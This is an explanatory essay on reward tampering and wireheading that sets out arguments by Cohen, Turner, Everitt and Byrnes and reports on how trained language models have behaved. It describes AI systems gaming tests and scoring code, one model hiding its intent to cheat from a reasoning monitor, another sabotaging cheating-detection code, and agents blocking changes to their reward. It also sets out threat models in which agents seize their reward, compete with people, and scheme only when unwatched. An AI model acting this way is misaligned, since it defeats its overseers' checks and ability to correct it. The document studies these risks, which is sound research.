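One unfamiliar plan a capable agent might consider is changing the reward itself. A dog with enough skill could make its brain register food without walking to the bowl. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. It covers any change an agent makes to the reward function, its inputs or its output to receive more reward.

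*AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of idealised learning agents, places an agent in a small grid world where it can collect ordinary rewards or step onto a tile that lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will go to the tile. Rats faced a similar choice in a 1954 experiment described in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). They could stimulate their own brains through an electrode, and kept doing so even when they needed food and sleep.

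Tampering with a reward differs from exploiting a badly written one. A cleaning robot that earns points for a clear floor and pushes the rubbish under a rug exploits its reward function without altering it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats tampering as one kind of reward hacking but notes that it needs a different remedy. A designer can close a loophole by writing a better reward, but preventing tampering requires keeping the agent from controlling the signal.

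### The argument that a capable agent would seize its reward

In a 2022 paper, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided, with catastrophic results. Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

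The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a card reading "1" in front of the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1, whatever the box displayed, and would learn that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

The argument needs six assumptions, and Cohen discusses how most of them could fail.

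| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Agents that designers deliberately make pessimistic about anything new |
| It does not consider the camera explanation far less likely from the start | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
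| Testing the two explanations costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its actions are varied enough to make gaining control possible | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can beat less capable opponents, including people | Agents no more capable than the people guarding them |

A numerical example can check the fourth assumption. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step, thinks the camera explanation has a 10% chance of being right, and loses one step's reward by running the test. If that explanation is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on every later step. With 1,000 steps left, the test has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40, compared with the 0.6 lost. With two steps left, the expected gain is only 0.04, so the test is not worthwhile.

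If the agent put a card in front of the camera, people would remove the card or switch the agent off, so the agent would have to stop them to keep its reward at 1. As Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder, it could always use more energy to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays. If the agent expects a million rewards of 1, cutting the risk of losing them all from one in a million to one in ten million raises the expected total by 0.9. Seeking such gains would put the agent in competition with people for all the energy on Earth. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the same rewards are worth only 10 in total, and the extra protection adds only 0.000009.

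Cohen argues that covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false would not solve the problem, because the camera explanation would still fit with a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

He is more interested in agents with short horizons. In one design, the operator and the agent share a sealed room, the agent can act only by displaying text, and it cares only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves. It might still flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything outside the room. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had described the incentive to gain power that such designs aim to remove.

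### Turner's reply

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to obtain reward. Alex Turner disputes that in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to it, and that the agent need not come to want reward.

His example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If none of those thoughts was about reward, the person comes to value pizza and friends more, but not reward itself. Someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would move towards wireheading.

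A robot might similarly learn to put rubbish in a bin because a trainer presses a reward button whenever it does so. By the time the robot works out what the button does, it already cares about putting rubbish in the bin. It can also foresee that if it pressed the button, it would be training itself to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. On Turner's account, this gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

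The usual counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, which is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but few people care only about having as many descendants as possible.

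Mathematical proofs show that some methods converge on the policy with the most reward, but these proofs typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A person who learned that way would eventually discover that cocaine on the other side of the world is very rewarding, and would set off to get it. Real agents cannot learn this way because trying every action would kill them.

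Turner concedes that an agent that happens to press the button early in training will probably press it again, so he advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. He also thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns methods that train an actor directly, such as PPO and REINFORCE. That leaves out many agents that plan, including most of those in this debate.

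Cohen answers in Hear This Idea that some tasks force an agent to work out what counts as success. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone says it "wants reward". He agrees that an agent trained only on chess may aim just to win. The disagreement is therefore partly about how general an agent's tasks will be.

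### One choice, judged in different ways

Everitt and colleagues use a grid world in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds. On each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose ten steps remain. The robot can immediately push a diamond into the goal area and receive 1 per step, or it can rewrite its reward program to give 100 per step even with the goal area empty.

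| How the robot chooses | Diamond | Rewriting | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to receive | 10 | 1,000 | Rewriting |
| By applying its present reward function to the future it predicts | 10 | 0 | Diamond |
| By habits that reward has strengthened | Strong habit | No habit | Diamond |
| By a critic trained only on diamonds and rocks | About 10 | Unknown, since the critic has never learned from such a case | Depends on the critic's error |
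| By a critic that has also learned from rewriting | About 10 | Approaching 1,000 | Rewriting |

Cohen's argument is about the first row, and Turner's is about the third. An agent with a learned critic starts in the fourth row, and one successful experiment could begin to move it to the fifth.

The second row is a design that Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Let R₀ be the reward function now, and R₁, R₂ and so on the functions that will be in force at later steps. An ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise

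R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

which it can increase by changing R₁. The redesigned agent maximises

R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + R₀(s₃) + …

Rewriting the program changes this sum only if it changes how many rocks and diamonds end up in the goal area. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) says the design avoids tampering with the reward function. LeCun's planner would have the same protection, since it applies its intrinsic cost to imagined states.

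This protection also gives the robot a reason to block changes to its reward function. Suppose the owner plans to make the robot collect rocks instead, starting after step five. If the robot allows the change, its present function gives it 1 per step for five steps, then −1 per step for five steps while it keeps a rock in the goal area. The total is 0, compared with 10 if it blocks the change. Everitt and colleagues count blocking as tampering too, and in one version of their design the robot avoids it by planning as though its present function will last. That robot gains nothing by blocking the change, but it also fails to prepare for it.

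The design also does not stop a robot from deceiving its own sensors. If the reward function counts diamonds in a camera image, a photograph of diamonds will score well under R₀. To avoid this, the function has to score the world model's estimate of where the diamonds are, which brings back the problem that the meaning of a learned model's internal states can change.

A critic learns from the rewards the agent receives, so if the agent ever tampers with its reward by accident, the TD rule will train the critic to value tampering. To prevent this, the designer would also have to calculate the training rewards with R₀.

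### Why people avoid drugs, and why some cannot stop

Human brains seem to contain both a reward function and a critic, so human behaviour should help answer this question. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted. The innate reward for taking the drug would be high, but the learned value of the plan is low, and people act on the learned value. Some people even alter their own reward system, as when a person with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone to block the drug's effect. Byrnes sees this as sensible from the person's point of view but alarming from a programmer's, because an agent that edits its own reward function is hard to predict.

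The example is not decisive, because addiction brings years of misery and a person who cared only about total reward might also refuse the drug. If a drug gives 10 today and −1 on every later day, with a daily discount factor of 0.99, its value is 10 − 99 = −89. A better test would be a pleasure with no bad consequences, and in that case Turner's guess about pizza supports the opposite conclusion.

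People who already take a drug raise a different question, which is why the craving can outlast the enjoyment. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs corrupt the prediction error itself. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the person expected. In simplified form, his rule is

δ = max( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) + D, D )

where D is the extra dopamine that the drug produces. The error can never fall below D, so learning cannot cancel it. The table compares food and a drug that both give a reward of 1, with D at 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and no value afterwards.

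| Experiences | Value of food | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 25.63 |

Without the "max", the drug would add D to the ordinary error, and its value would settle at 1.5, as if it were a slightly better food. With the "max", its value grows by 0.25 per dose without limit, and the person will give up more and more to get it. That person is no longer pursuing reward in any ordinary sense, because the critic's estimate has permanently diverged from the reward.

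Redish's rule predicts that drug rewards should prevent blocking, the effect in which an animal learns little about a light if a tone already predicts the food. With a drug, the error stays at D or above even when the tone fully predicts the dose, so the light should still gain value. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats with cocaine and found that blocking did occur. A 2014 study of nicotine by Jaffe and others found blocking absent only in rats that responded strongly to the drug. The simple form of the model is therefore wrong about cocaine, though something like it may hold for some animals and drugs. Steinberg's work in rats had shown that a burst of dopamine at an expected reward can undo blocking, so the mechanism is possible, but a drug's effect is not simply a burst of that kind. Redish and his colleagues later treated the runaway error as one of several ways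 in which decision-making can fail in addiction.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers another possible explanation of why people resist pleasure. It compares a reward signal to the image on the retina, which the brain uses to judge an object's distance. People do not try to obtain a particular retinal image. Reward might similarly be evidence about an underlying quantity, "basic value", that the mind tries to estimate and increase. Stimulating one's own reward circuits would then be like arranging an optical illusion, and a person who knew the cause could discount the signal. Someone who wants a doughnut may also want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without another bite to learn from.

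*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed a similar artificial agent, which uses rewards to learn what it should value and has its actions constrained to remove the incentive to wirehead. Both ideas depend on the agent's assumptions about what the reward is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx notes that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if the signal is sweetness and the true target is healthy eating.

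### Stopping the critic's training too late or too early

Byrnes's position falls between Cohen's and Turner's. He expects an agent that uses its critic to choose plans, while training makes the critic approximate the reward more and more closely. Whether the agent ends up pursuing reward depends on how far this process, which he calls "sculpting", has gone.

A robot might earn a reward of 1 for tidying a room. Covering its camera would earn it 5, because the reward program counts visible mess. Throwing away a vase should earn it a reward of −2, but early in training the robot has not yet thrown one away.

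| Action | Reward | Critic frozen early | Critic trained fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the room | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Throwing away the vase | −2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Covering the camera | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The fully trained critic has learned the camera trick. Freezing it early would prevent this, but would also keep it from learning about the vase. Byrnes calls the first problem over-sculpting and the second under-sculpting, and says he has no elegant solution. Switching off all learning after a fixed time seems too crude to him. A designer could instead pause updates only in certain situations, but would need to know which ones.

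He thinks human compassion relies on something like this. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button on the first day. Pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and saves 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. Each day the bargain gets worse. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses to press it even though nobody would ever find out.

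A standard reinforcement-learning agent that had gained from each earlier bargain, and never suffered for it, would learn that such bargains are good. Byrnes argues that people differ because their reward depends partly on their thoughts, and the thought of suffering aliens is unpleasant. In his account, the predictor behind that feeling learns only when other people are present, so harming distant strangers without consequences does not teach people that it is fine. This explanation fits the case, but it relies on his untested account of how social feelings are learned.

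### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Almost all rewards in machine learning are of this kind, though curiosity rewards are an exception. His example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* is a penalty for lying. The program can only punish a lie that it detects, so this sensible-sounding penalty is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous.

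Suppose an undetected lie gives the agent a reward of 1 and a detected lie gives it −10. If detection is random, lying has a positive average reward only when the chance of detection is below 1/11, or about 9%. A trainer who catches 20% of lies at random therefore discourages lying, because its average reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. If the trainer instead catches every lie in the 20% of situations where someone is checking, and none elsewhere, a critic that can distinguish the two kinds of situation will learn a value of −10 for lying when watched and +1 when not. A larger penalty would lower the value of lying when watched but leave the value of lying when unwatched at +1.

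Byrnes expects such an agent to start with small, deniable offences and eventually look for chances to escape or seize power while appearing cooperative. He calls this scheming. He argues that it applies most clearly to agents that learn as the brain does, and also to future language models if their abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning.

The best practical response is to set traps by secretly watching some of the situations that look unwatched. In the example, if more than 9% of these situations are traps and the agent cannot tell which, it can expect to lose more than it gains by lying. This defence weakens as the stakes rise. If the penalty stayed at 10, an escape worth 1,000 to the agent would still be worth attempting unless at least 99% of such opportunities were traps. A more capable agent may also recognise the traps.

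Another reply, drawing on Turner, is that if trainers catch nearly all of an agent's early lies, the agent may develop a general aversion to lying and never try it in situations where it would be rewarded. Its critic would be under-sculpted in a helpful way, because it would not learn that some lies are rewarded. This could work, but it relies on the agent not exploring, and occasional successful lies would gradually weaken the aversion until it was gone.

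A third approach is to base the reward partly on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes considers this promising because human social motives seem to work this way. But an agent can learn to defeat a detector of bad thoughts, just as it can learn to hide bad actions.

A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes making the agent so averse to risk that its other aims matter little. Its satisfaction with wealth w would be 1 − e^(−aw), which can never exceed 1. If a is 1, the agent would value a certain payment of 2.3 as much as a 90% chance of unlimited wealth, since each is worth 0.9. People could then dissuade it from a risky rebellion with a small guaranteed payment. The scheme works only if training gives the agent this attitude to risk and the agent keeps it in situations unlike its training.

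### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton made a more optimistic proposal in April 2025. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that AI systems have learned most of what they can from human text and should now learn from long streams of their own experience. Human judges who rate an answer before anyone acts on it cannot reward ideas better than their own, so Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences such as exam results, energy use or a patient's heart rate.

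The user would decide which measurements count. If someone asks for help getting fit, a neural network might turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's later feedback would adjust that network. Silver and Sutton suggest that such feedback could correct mistakes before they become disasters. If an AI started turning the world into paperclips, as in the standard thought experiment, people would show concern early on and the reward would change.

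This addresses a weakness of fixed rewards, which is that nothing inside the learning process can correct them. It works best for faults that users notice and an agent cannot hide. But all the measurements are of visible behaviour or states of the world, so Byrnes's argument about getting caught applies to them. The agent can also influence the user's approval. Byrnes imagines an agent that secures good feedback by kidnapping its users' families. An agent might also use milder methods, such as shaking the step counter or persuading the user that everything is going well. And if the agent foresees that feedback will change its reward, it has the same reason to interfere as the robot whose owner wanted rocks.

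Byrnes calls Silver and Sutton's treatment of reward "cursory and flawed", but credits them for having a proposal at all. He says most researchers work on how to maximise a reward function and barely consider what it should contain.

### What trained language models have done

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, counts a substitute reward as safe only if raising the expected return on it never lowers the expected return on the true reward. The paper shows that few substitutes meet this strict standard. Leaving out parts of the true reward does not help much. For example, an agent rewarded only for a tidy kitchen can increase its reward by moving the mess into the hall.

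Language models trained on programmatic checks have repeatedly found such gaps. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. In the first set, the model could often see the scoring code, which may explain the difference.

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned during training to make coding tests pass without solving the problems. A monitoring model given its written reasoning detected far more of this cheating than one given only its actions. When the researchers added a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the first model learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. This is close to what Byrnes predicts, and it happened with a reward based partly on something like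 the model's thoughts.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model learned to cheat on coding tasks used in real training, after reading documents that described the tricks. The model also began to misbehave in other ways. In 12% of tests, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, which supports Turner's claim that what a reward teaches an agent depends on what the agent was computing when it received the reward.

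This evidence does not settle whether the models pursue reward. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that a model that hardcodes test answers has found an unintended solution, which is different from valuing the reward signal. When a model writes "this will get a higher reward", the phrase may only mean "this will do well". One commenter objects that a model told to make a program run faster overwrote the timer to return zeros, which looks much more like tampering.

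Direct evidence of tampering is limited. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a model that had practised easier kinds of cheating rewrote its own reward code in fewer than one trial in 500. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports that small models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward, without a matching improvement in their work. The set-up gave these models control of the reward signal, so they did not have to discover it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models encounter text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training can strengthen thoughts about it.

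These models are a poor guide to agents with explicit critics, because some learned without a critic and those trained with one normally act without it once released. Their behaviour shows that optimising an actor for reward finds loopholes, and that penalties can teach it to hide its cheating, but it doesn't show how a planner would rate a loophole it had never tried. To find that out, researchers would have to let a planning agent choose between doing the task for no reward and getting the reward without doing the task, once before its critic had learned from any tampering and once after.
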